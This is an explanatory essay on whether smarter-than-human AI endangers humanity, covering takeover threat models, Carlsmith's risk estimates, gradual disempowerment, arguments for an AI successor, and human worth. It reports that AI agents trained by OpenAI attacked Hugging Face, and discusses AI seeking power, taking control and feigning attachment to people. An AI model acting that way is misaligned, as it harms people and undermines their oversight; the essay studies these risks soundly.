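Being a copy has drawbacks. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, whereas people with different ideas can catch one another's errors. Most current models also don't keep what they learn from their work, so that knowledge spreads only when a developer trains a new version. And all the copies need chips and electricity, which people control for now.

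### What the makers can control

Carlsmith thinks a more important weakness in the comparison with apes is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, and could not have chosen which early humans had children. People, by contrast, choose what to train an AI system on and which behaviour to reward. They can also test the system before giving it any power, and discard it if it fails.

This is the best reason to doubt that humans must share the apes' fate, but it helps only if training reliably produces the goals that developers want. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans still invented contraception. Similarly, training may reward a machine for good behaviour without giving it the motive its developers intended. OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face but did not intend the attack.

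Several developers are also building these machines. If one company builds a cautious system and another builds one that earns more by taking risks, customers and investors may favour the second. Competition would then help to select the machines' goals, whatever each developer preferred.

### A world that looks much the same

If intelligence turned into power quickly, we might expect signs of it by now. In July 2026 Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, and that people had clearly invented machines more intelligent than themselves. "And yet…the world remains much the same," he added. Employment had not changed significantly, productivity was growing well but not amazingly, and long-distance trucking had slightly more jobs than ten years earlier. In February he had written that humanity's destiny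 was mostly out of its hands.

Smith discusses two kinds of explanation. One, from the writer Ruxandra Teslo, is that governance and other frictions are slowing AI's effects. The other is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits performance in many areas, and that AI therefore won't forecast elections much better than trained people can.

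Frictions would only delay any loss of human power. Diminishing returns would matter more, because even a superintelligent strategist might have only a small advantage over people in any one contest. But a small advantage adds up over many contests. If machines had a 55% chance of winning each one, they would have about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests and about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Smith also points out that even if each AI system is no more intelligent than a person, people can increase the amount of AI by building data centres, while the human population is set to shrink.

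Smith's observation is therefore good evidence that superior performance in fields like mathematics doesn't bring power straight away, but weak evidence about the next few decades. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, yet American factories didn't get most of the benefit of electricity until the 1920s. Employment figures are also a poor measure of who is in control, because a manager who approves everything an AI system recommends still has a job.

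### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals seem a closer comparison than gorillas, because they also had large brains, made stone tools and used fire. They disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals had flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine could do this much better.

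Nobody knows whether modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals. Modern humans may have outlasted them because they had larger social networks or better clothing, or were simply more numerous. Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated small Neanderthal populations in 2019 and found that inbreeding, a shortage of mates and bad luck might have been enough to wipe them out, even without competition from modern humans. Modern humans had also reached what is now Israel by about 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals lived there afterwards, so modern humans did not prevail everywhere from the start.

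The Neanderthal case still shows that one species could replace another without a war or a plan. Suppose two groups of equal size share land that can feed only a fixed number of people, and one raises 2% more surviving children in each generation. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, it will outnumber the other by roughly 52 to 1, though nobody would have noticed much change in a lifetime. The Neanderthals did not vanish completely, since most people outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from them.

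The comparison with Neanderthals is much less useful for predicting how machines would behave. Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals and sheltered in the same caves. Machines might compete with people for land and electricity, but they don't need food. Unlike Neanderthals, machines are also designed by people and can't have children with them.

### Takeover by force

Life with more intelligent machines could turn out in at least three ways. The machines might take power by force, people might gradually lose influence without anyone intending it, or the two might coexist.

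The usual argument for expecting a takeover is that power helps with almost any goal. A machine trying to cure a disease could achieve more with extra computers, and would achieve nothing if someone switched it off. Carlsmith contrasts such machines with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Cegłowski argues that intelligence need not bring ambition, citing a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft. But developers have good reason to train AI agents that persist until they finish a task, since few customers would want one that didn't.

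Carlsmith splits the argument into steps and estimates the chance of each by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
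| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 5.4%. He gives a 95% probability to the final step, that this would be an existential catastrophe, which brings the total to about 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The total depends heavily on individual steps, and would double if the third were 80% rather than 40%.

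Hinton gives a higher estimate, putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20% (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). "Now we're creating alien beings," he told the *Guardian* in October, adding that people have only a couple of years to adapt. Jensen Huang, chief executive of chip company Nvidia, had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that this figure was "not grounded on science". According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026), Huang also said that a claim isn't scientific just because it comes from a scientist.

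Huang is right that Hinton's figure is a personal judgement. Carlsmith's figures are too, although setting out the steps lets critics see which ones they reject. Hinton replies that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed, but that also applies to reassuring figures, including Huang's. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, Huang gives a "0% chance" that the world will end by 2030, in response to a warning from the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. He and Hinton may not be far apart over so short a period, since a 15% risk spread evenly over 30 years would come to only about 2% by the end of 2030.

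Hinton says he isn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His comparison works only if people could manage well enough without more advanced AI, because someone fleeing a flood might board that bus.

Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still need radiologists. But he backed neural networks for decades while most of his field doubted them. In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, he points to Huang's financial interest in selling more chips. Huang says Nvidia's success depends on safe products, but neither man's motives show how large the risk is.

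Huang also said that AI companies shouldn't ship models they can't control (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). Withholding such models would protect customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models still in testing.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose power without any machine seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, these institutions would have less reason to give people what they want.

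Suppose, for example, that taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike that halved wages would cost it 40% of its revenue, so it has to take workers seriously. If taxes on AI companies later supplied most of the revenue and taxes on wages only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. Some states funded by oil already depend little on taxing their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic.

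Kulveit and colleagues think losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in the others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence elections, for example, and governments could then weaken the laws that protect people's incomes. Patel's automated firms would fit this account well, because a firm that waited for a person to approve every decision would lose business to one that didn't.

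Machines could displace people this way just by being cheaper and good enough, without wanting anything or being more intelligent than people. So they could still displace people even if every objection to the second species argument succeeded.

However, people don't have to work to have influence. Pensioners vote, own property and do well in many democracies. If ordinary people owned shares in the automated firms and kept the vote, they might do well too. But pensioners have an advantage that people in such an economy would lack, because today's workers expect to retire and so have a reason to protect pensions. The outcome would depend a lot on whether people secured their rights before their work lost its value.

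### Living alongside machines

In a 2017 blog post, Altman argued that humans and machines should merge, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. The merger could take forms ranging from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. But the machine might do most of the thinking in any of these, including a brain implant, and then merging would not keep people in control.

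Hinton would rather change what the machines care about. He told NDTV that people should spend a lot of money finding out whether they can create AIs that will "always like us more than they like themselves". At a conference in 2025 he compared this to motherhood, saying that a baby controlling its mother was the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

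Evolution produced maternal care, so at least one kind of mind can have such a motive. But AI developers would need a way to tell real care from an imitation. Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers living among them in Alaska. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Treadwell's affection for the bears was not evidence of how they saw him. AI could be even harder to read, because developers train it to seem human and it might have reasons to appear more attached to people than it is.

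Carlsmith thinks some AI systems may be "fellow creatures" that deserve care and curiosity, and that people should be able to recognise this while still protecting themselves from AI. Coexistence would then involve obligations on both sides, which the comparison with a mother and baby leaves out.

Even if Hinton's proposal worked, people might not stay in charge. A mother responds when her baby cries, but she also decides where it lives and what it may touch. Babies grow up and take over these decisions, but people who remained much less intelligent than their machines might never be able to.

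## Should people welcome a more intelligent successor?

Some AI researchers and philosophers think that humanity should give up its place willingly. Their view is easiest to assess in a case without war or takeover. Suppose people build machines more intelligent than themselves, and everyone then freely chooses to have no more children. The machines look after people well for the rest of their lives. Within about 120 years the last human dies, and the machines carry on.

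An article in Salon (2023) distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. A peaceful handover to a more intelligent successor would be terminal but not final, a difference that supporters of succession consider decisive.

### Children of the mind

In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He called them "children of our minds" because they would grow out of human work, learn human skills and share human goals. Parents usually want their children to outdo them, and he thought people would want the same for these machines. In a 1995 interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the previous one.

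The case for welcoming a more intelligent successor has some merit. Everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years with or without a handover, so a handover would change only who comes next. Samuel Butler expected machines to succeed humanity, but he wanted people to destroy them.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further than Moravec. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as accepting that the machines may "displace us from existence". In an interview with Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no one governs the whole world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human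 level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power.

The last of these is close to the second species argument and has the same weaknesses. Even if all four are true, they don't show that people should welcome a successor. Death is inevitable too, and doctors are still right to delay it. Pride isn't enough either, since parents can be ashamed of how their children turn out. Whether succession would be good must depend on what the machines are like.

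The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella accepts that condition. He organises meetings about what he calls a "worthy successor", and a *Wired* report reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes his aim as a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He thinks it would have to be conscious. His standard excludes most of the machines people might build, but a persuasive machine could get people to prefer it without being wise. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with Faggella at one meeting, saying he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

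*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea of welcoming an AI successor spreads because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful. Someone who builds AI may find it a relief to believe that replacing humanity would be heroic. This may explain the idea's appeal, but the idea could still be true even if people believe it for bad reasons.

### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller doesn't rely on pride or inevitability. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues from the well-being of future generations. In outline:

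1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy, so artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans do.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would do more good if they went to these creatures.
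4. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a fairly low cost to ourselves, we should, even if that changes who those generations are.
5. A peaceful handover would cost living people fairly little, and it would not wrong the humans who were never born.
6. So once such creatures are possible, humanity should choose to die out and leave its resources to them.

Premises 2 and 3 contain the claim that successors would have better lives. Shiller's paper doesn't state the second half of premise 5, but he needs it, because otherwise the handover would wrong billions of people. He rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, calling it only the "good and decent thing" to do.

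Shiller's defence of premise 4 starts with climate change. If people keep burning coal, different couples will meet and have different children than if they stop. Those who grow up in the hotter world can't complain that they would have been better off otherwise, because they would never have existed. Most people still think it is wrong to ruin the climate for profit. Shiller argues that if we have a reason not to choose a worse-off population over a better-off one, we have a similar reason to choose the better-off one when doing so requires little sacrifice.

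However, it is hard to accept both premise 4 and premise 5. In *On the survival of mankind*, Narveson (1983) argues that if morality rests on agreements or individual rights, people who don't exist can't have claims on us, so there is no duty to keep the species going. That supports premise 5. But the machines don't exist yet either, so on this view nobody has a duty to create them, however happy they would be. The handover would be permissible, but there would be no particular reason to choose it.

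Alternatively, we could count the well-being of everyone who might exist. The machines' gain would then have to outweigh the loss to unborn humans. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion humans with a well-being of 5 each or 20 billion machines with 8 each. The machines' total would be much higher, at 160 billion compared with 50 billion. But 100 billion machines with a well-being of only 2 each would have an even higher total, 200 billion. Simply adding up well-being could therefore favour successors whose lives were worse than ours, which isn't what Shiller proposes. He doesn't commit to any theory of what we owe future generations, and he accepts that readers may take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

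One objection is that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller replies that designing good lives from scratch would probably be easier than repairing bodies that evolved for survival, and that even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space. The slow progress of embryo selection supports his first point.

### A world with nobody in it

If the machines that succeed humans are not conscious, the handover could be a disaster that nobody would notice. They might write symphonies, prove theorems and run cities without experiencing anything, in a world that Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children. Nothing would be good or bad for them, so once the last human had died, nothing would be good for anyone.

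Shiller assumes that machines can be conscious and argues for it only briefly. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether they are conscious. Asking the machines wouldn't settle the question, because a system trained on human writing will have learned to describe feelings whether or not it has any.

Chalmers offers a reason for optimism in a thought experiment where surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Your behaviour never changes, and you keep saying that you see colours and feel pain. If the final silicon brain has no experience, either your experience vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded while you kept insisting that it was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious.

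His argument applies best to machines that closely copy a brain, and less well to designs unlike a brain. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi rejects the conclusion for conventional computers. According to his theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so a conventional computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran.

Doubt about whether the machines would be conscious doesn't by itself refute Shiller's argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they are conscious, and that if they are, their lives will be three times as good as ours. The expected value is then 1.5 times that of human lives, so someone who cared only about expected value would accept a 50% chance of a world with no conscious beings. But that person should still prefer to study consciousness first. If the machines could flourish for a million years, a 200-year delay would take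 up only 0.02% of that time and might prevent an irreversible mistake.

### What the living could object to

The imaginary handover goes smoothly because everyone agrees to it. In reality many people would want children, and the happiness of future machines wouldn't entitle anyone to stop them from having any. A person's claims limit what others may do for the sake of a better overall outcome. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, even though five lives are worth more than one.

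Shiller respects this limit, but it makes his proposal very hard to carry out. If 99% of eight billion people stopped having children and each couple among the other 80 million raised three, that group would grow by half every generation and pass eight billion after 12 generations, or about 360 years. Shiller also suggests a gradual decline. At one child per couple, it would take about 33 generations, or a thousand years, to get from eight billion people to one, and any generation could change its mind. Without force, humans would probably still be living alongside the machines.

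The handover might also be worse for the last generations than Shiller expects. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do would seem pointless if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. For example, few would start on a cure for cancer that might take a century. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that machines could help, because human-like lives that continued after ours could give our own more meaning. This seems right for a mathematician, whose theorems the machines could use, but less so for a cancer researcher, whose cure they wouldn't need. The argument also applies just as well if people keep having children alongside the machines.

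### Keeping what already exists

Even if every living person were content, something valuable might still be lost. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher, was conservative about what to preserve rather than in his party politics. In one of his examples, someone happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person treats the first statue as a container for beauty instead of valuing the statue itself.

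Humanity may deserve the same attitude. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the view that we should keep humanity going because it has value in itself, rather than to increase the number of happy lives. If that view is right, Shiller's comparison of well-being leaves out part of what the handover would destroy.

But people don't try to preserve everything of value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that we have no reason to keep a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one is available. Nebel proposes a narrower principle, that we have reason to preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when its survival is good *for it*. This explains why it would be wrong to kill someone to make room for a happier person. The victim would lose years of life, while the happier person would miss nothing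 by never existing.

In the peaceful handover, nobody loses any years of life. Nebel's principle therefore counts against it only if humanity's survival can be good for humanity itself, beyond what is good for each person. Nebel is willing to say this about friendships and ecosystems, so humanity might qualify too. *'Humanity'* observes that people often seem to think of humanity as a corporate body, independent of its members. But it is hard to say how closing an old university, for example, affects the university itself, apart from the people who study there or care about it.

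One can also accept Cohen's examples without accepting his conclusion. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who want the best overall outcome can count a thing's history as part of its value. An original manuscript is then worth more than a perfect copy, and a species with a history of at least 200,000 years is worth more than an otherwise equal newcomer. But a large enough improvement could outweigh this extra value, and Shiller promises a very large one. According to *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cohen's own bias isn't absolute either.

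Shiller would also allow a few small human communities to remain, which would technically save the species. That would hardly satisfy Cohen, since one of his favourite examples of something worth preserving was an Oxford college, and a few thousand people could not maintain the world's universities, languages and cities. However, Cohen's argument gives people no reason to insist on being the most intelligent species, because a human civilisation could survive intact alongside a more intelligent one.

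### Loyalty or prejudice?

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. Grau (2016) explains and defends his argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams thought that nothing matters to the universe, but things matter to people, especially other people. In his view, someone who says it would be "simply better" for the world to contain more rational or happier creatures is judging from a viewpoint that nobody occupies. So "it's a human being" can be a good reason to help someone, and it needs no further justification.

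Williams imagined that aliens more intelligent and better than people came to Earth and concluded that the world would be better without humans. He thought the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). In the handover, the machines might give people excellent arguments for having no more children. If Williams was right, people could follow every step of those arguments and still refuse.

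Critics call favouring our own species "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Shiller says attachment to our own species leads to the same kind of bias as attachment to our own race or sex. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that being human is only a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, which is as arbitrary as skin colour. He asks us to imagine discovering that half of the population is made of silicon. He thinks we probably wouldn't care much, and concludes that species isn't what matters to us.

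Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biological one. Our silicon neighbours would still count as human in that sense because they would have shared our lives all along. This answers Savulescu well, but it also supports Moravec. If silicon people can count as human, machines that grew up among us might too, and loyalty to humanity would include them.

The comparison with racism also fits mistreating existing machines better than it fits declining to build them. Racists deny existing people what they are owed, but a decision not to build a machine deprives no one. Critics could reply that a government would be racist if it paid only white couples to have children, even though no unborn child would be wronged. But that policy would insult living people of other races, whereas machines that haven't been built can't be insulted. Once conscious machines exist,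 people could mistreat them, and "they aren't human" would be a poor excuse. Even then, treating them fairly wouldn't require people to stop having children, just as a family doesn't have to remain childless to be fair to its neighbours.

Savulescu's better reply to Williams is that people who favour successors can appeal to things humans already value, such as understanding and freedom from suffering, rather than to the universe. Grau accepts this, but says that those values have no firmer foundation than loyalty to humanity does. Williams therefore shows that people may side with humans, but not that those who side with the machines are mistaken.

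### Is more intelligent the same as better?

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, by which he means raising human abilities far beyond anything now possible. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he accepts smaller improvements but argues that what is valuable for one kind of being may not be valuable for another. Suppose a woman trains for a year to run a marathon in four hours. If an enhancement let her finish in ten minutes without effort, she would be a far better runner but would lose what she valued about running.

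Growing up has a similar effect. Adults lose their delight in hide-and-seek, but few wish to be children again. Agar can answer that children grow into a life they already share with the adults around them, whereas nobody knows what a radically enhanced person would care about. Either way, his argument gives people a reason not to *become* successors. It is weaker against the handover, because nobody changes and the machines would never have enjoyed marathons.

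Another of Agar's arguments does apply to the handover. Most people think a mouse has lower moral status than a person, and that scientists may sometimes sacrifice mice to save human lives. If machines were as far above us as we are above mice, they might have a higher status still, and it might be permissible to sacrifice people for them. Agar thinks this danger makes it wrong to create them.

However, moral status may not keep rising with intelligence. A Nobel laureate has no greater right to life than someone with a learning disability. *Gorgons Visit Earth* imagines highly advanced aliens and argues that they would recognise all moral agents as equals. Speaking of Research defends experiments on animals, so it has an interest in setting the threshold for equal status just below humans. But if every gain in intelligence raised a person's status, it would be hard to explain why people are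 equal. If there is a threshold and humans are above it, a more intelligent successor would matter as much as a person but no more.

Greater intelligence also doesn't always make a life go better. It helps people get what they want, but it can give them more to worry about. Shiller's argument depends on well-being, so it implies that a contented machine of ordinary intelligence would be a better successor than a brilliant but miserable one. If simple pleasures took the fewest resources to provide, the best successor might even be huge numbers of small, happy minds that never did any science, which would probably appal Sutton and Faggella.

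Moravec compares these machines to children, but having descendants isn't the same as being replaced. Descendants don't need to share our genes. An adopted child inherits a family's language, stories and some of its values, and a machine that learns from human writing could inherit some of these too. If it cared about what people had cared about, it would be reasonable to call it a descendant. But parents who adopt don't usually have to give up their other children. Moravec's comparison is a reason to have machine descendants as well as human ones, while the handover also requires humanity to end.

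Premise 3, that humans and machines would compete for limited resources, is the only reason for that extra step. Shiller has the Earth's resources in mind, but machines that need no air or food could live elsewhere. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so successors who left the planet to humans could, in principle, still use almost all of the rest.

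## Which human qualities would keep their value?

If humans lived alongside more intelligent machines, many people would find it hard to accept that humans were no longer the best thinkers on Earth. Aristotle held that reason sets humans apart from other animals, and in 1758 Carl Linnaeus named the species *Homo sapiens*, "wise man". People could respond by valuing themselves for qualities other than intelligence, such as kindness or creativity.

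This proposal can depend on any of three claims about a quality:

- Machines will lack it.
- It matters even if machines have it.
- It matters because a human has it.

Progress in AI can disprove the claim that machines will lack a human quality, but not the claim that the quality is valuable in people. A comedian, for example, might believe that no machine will ever be funny. She might also believe that being funny makes her own life better, however many funny machines there are, and that her father's jokes are precious because they are his. A machine that made audiences laugh would disprove the first belief but give her no reason to abandon the other two.

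Progress can still make a quality less useful to other people. Until the mid-twentieth century, observatories and engineering firms employed people known as "computers" to do arithmetic. It is still good to be quick at arithmetic, but hardly anyone pays for it now.

### Care

Machines already write comforting messages well. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions posted on Reddit. Health professionals who didn't know the source rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, but under 5% of the doctors' answers. The doctors were volunteers, and their answers were about a quarter as long. In 2025 Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing AI replies with those of trained crisis responders. In four experiments with 556 people, raters found the AI replies more compassionate, even when they knew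 which were which.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) found that people rated AI-written replies as more empathic when they were told a human had written them. In nine studies, 6,282 people received AI-written replies about emotional situations of their own, each labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The human label raised ratings for short and long replies, with different delays and with several language models. Ratings fell when people suspected that AI had helped the supposed human. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

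The two sets of results may differ because Ovsyannikova's raters were judging replies to other people, while someone with a problem of their own may want more than good wording. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that Rubin and colleagues count understanding, "feeling with" and caring as parts of empathy, and that the label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

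There is a sensible reason to prefer a human listener. A friend who listens for an hour gives up some of her limited time, which is evidence that you matter to her. A program can talk to thousands of people at once, so it gives up almost nothing by listening to you. But part of the preference seems to be prejudice. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which people preferred AI-written therapy transcripts until they learned who had written them. They then rated the human transcripts higher for empathy and for factual correctness, which doesn't depend on who wrote them.

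These studies measure how a reply affects the reader, so they don't show whether a machine could care. If it couldn't, human care would offer something a machine's replies lack. But people tire of caring, and they favour family and friends over strangers. Some lonely people have nobody to talk to except a machine. Every reply in Rubin's studies came from AI, so the people who valued the "human" replies more were mistaken about who wrote them. A company that hid its use of AI could therefore get the benefit of the human label without employing people to write its replies.

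### Creativity

People treat art in a similar way. *Defending humankind* (Millet et al., 2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 people liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when its label said that AI had made it. Millet and colleagues attribute this bias to a threat to the belief that only humans can be artistically creative, and it was stronger among people who held that belief firmly.

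That belief doesn't fully explain the preference for human art, so the preference may outlast it. People cared about who had made a picture long before AI. In 1937 the Dutch art historian Abraham Bredius hailed *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had forged it, and its reputation collapsed, though the painting itself hadn't changed. Viewers had admired it partly as something Vermeer had achieved. Van Meegeren was human too, so they cared about which person had made it and when, not only that a human had.

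Creativity also matters to the person who creates. An amateur who spends a Sunday painting a poor watercolour of a harbour could get a better picture from AI in seconds, but she would miss the pleasure of painting and would probably look at the harbour less carefully.

### Bodies, deaths and shared pasts

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, argues that human intelligence develops through life in a body. People can learn from an illness, an embrace after a quarrel or a sunset, and the note expresses doubt that any device working only with data could match this. It describes AI as lacking a physical body, which is not true of AI that controls robots. It is harder to know whether a robot could feel an embrace, and better robotic hands would not answer that question.

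People have reasons to value their bodies whether or not humans remain the most intelligent species. Swimming in the sea would be no less pleasant if robots enjoyed it too. Someone about to start chemotherapy may also want to talk to a person who has had it, because that person faced the same fear with the same kind of body.

Mortality is an odder thing to prize, since people try hard to avoid death. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that we should still be glad that life ends. His example was Elina Makropulos, a woman in a play by Karel Čapek whom an elixir has kept alive for 342 years. Everything bores her, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thought that anyone who kept the same character for long enough would run out of things worth doing. He may be right about endless life, but his argument is a weak reason to be content with eighty years.

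Courage is a better reason to think that mortality matters. A firefighter who enters a burning house is braver than a robot whose software is backed up, because she risks her only life and the robot risks only equipment. But a machine that nobody could restore would risk as much as she does, so this bravery depends on having something irreplaceable to lose. And if the robot could rescue the family inside just as well, it would be wrong to send her in.

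Shared history is the clearest case of something that matters because of who has it. Suppose an AI learned everything your sister knows about your childhood and could talk exactly as she does. It still wouldn't have been there, and greater intelligence wouldn't make up for that. But most humans weren't there either, and someone who talks to the same AI every day for twenty years might share more history with it than with most other people.

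### Someone to answer for it

According to the Vatican note, people should have ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI because, between a person and a machine, only the person is truly a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. Pope Leo XIV returned to this subject on 30 October 2026 in an address to AI scientists at the Vatican. Stuart Russell was in the audience, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

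Pope Leo said, "Machines are tools, not persons," according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He opposed giving AI systems legal personhood because people who were harmed might have to confront "a faceless entity". He also wanted decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight.

Leo's argument rests partly on the claim that AI systems feel nothing and don't know from within what responsibility means. That might not be true of future machines. His point about accountability would still hold, because it concerns what people owe one another. Companies are already legal persons, though they have no feelings, and their owners have sometimes used them to avoid paying for harm. A defendant may also want a judge who lives under the same laws and could stand trial herself.

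However, keeping a human responsible can do harm. Suppose human judges convict five of every hundred innocent defendants, and a machine would convict only one. Insisting on human judges would send four more of every hundred innocent defendants to prison. Human responsibility can also become a formality. An official who must approve 400 of a machine's decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

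### Worth without ranking

None of these qualities explains why a person matters. A selfish, unimaginative man with no friends has the same right to life as anyone else. Philosophers and churches have offered several accounts of human worth that don't rank people by ability.

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant contrasted dignity with price. Something that has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but nothing can replace something that has dignity. Kant thought that people have dignity because they can act on moral principles they recognise for themselves, instead of simply following their desires, and that we must therefore never treat anyone merely as a means. This dignity doesn't come in degrees, so a genius has no more of it than anyone else.

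Kant meant his account of dignity to cover every rational being, so a machine that could act on moral principles would have dignity too, without reducing anyone else's. Newborns and people with severe dementia are a bigger problem for his account, because they can't act on moral principles.

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha was born with severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the idea that moral status depends on cognitive ability. In her view, people matter as members of a community bound by care, and everyone is "some mother's child". This includes babies and people with dementia. But communities decide whom to include, and could choose to admit machines. They have also often excluded people unjustly, so membership can't be the only ground of worth.

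*Antiqua et Nova* says that a person's worth comes from having been created in the image of God and remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. The note also warns against measuring human and artificial intelligence on the same scale, since that can lead people to value one another for the work they can do.

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes his view that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements". But he hasn't always kept dignity separate from ability. In December 2025, according to *Pope Leo* in the newsletter Letters from Leo, he located dignity in the ability to reflect, choose freely, love unconditionally and form authentic relationships. A person in a coma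 can do none of these. *Antiqua et Nova* may reconcile the two views by treating the capacity for understanding as part of human nature, whether a person exercises it well or poorly.

Nothing an AI system did could refute this account, but it is unlikely to persuade people who don't believe in God. It also doesn't clearly exclude machines. In 1950 Turing considered the objection that God has given souls only to humans. He replied that this would limit God's power, and that building thinking machines usurps that power no more than having children does.

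Bostrom argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that posthumans, beings whom technology has made "more than human", could also have dignity. First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”* quotes his reason, which is that dignity consists in what we are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin". Kant could have agreed, since he thought any rational being had dignity, whatever it was made of.

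Bostrom's *Dignity and Enhancement* also uses "dignity" in a second sense, to mean a quality, a kind of excellence that comes in degrees and isn't limited to humans. People use the word this way when they admire someone for staying calm under insult. Dignity in this sense can't make everyone equal, because enhanced people might have more of it than others.

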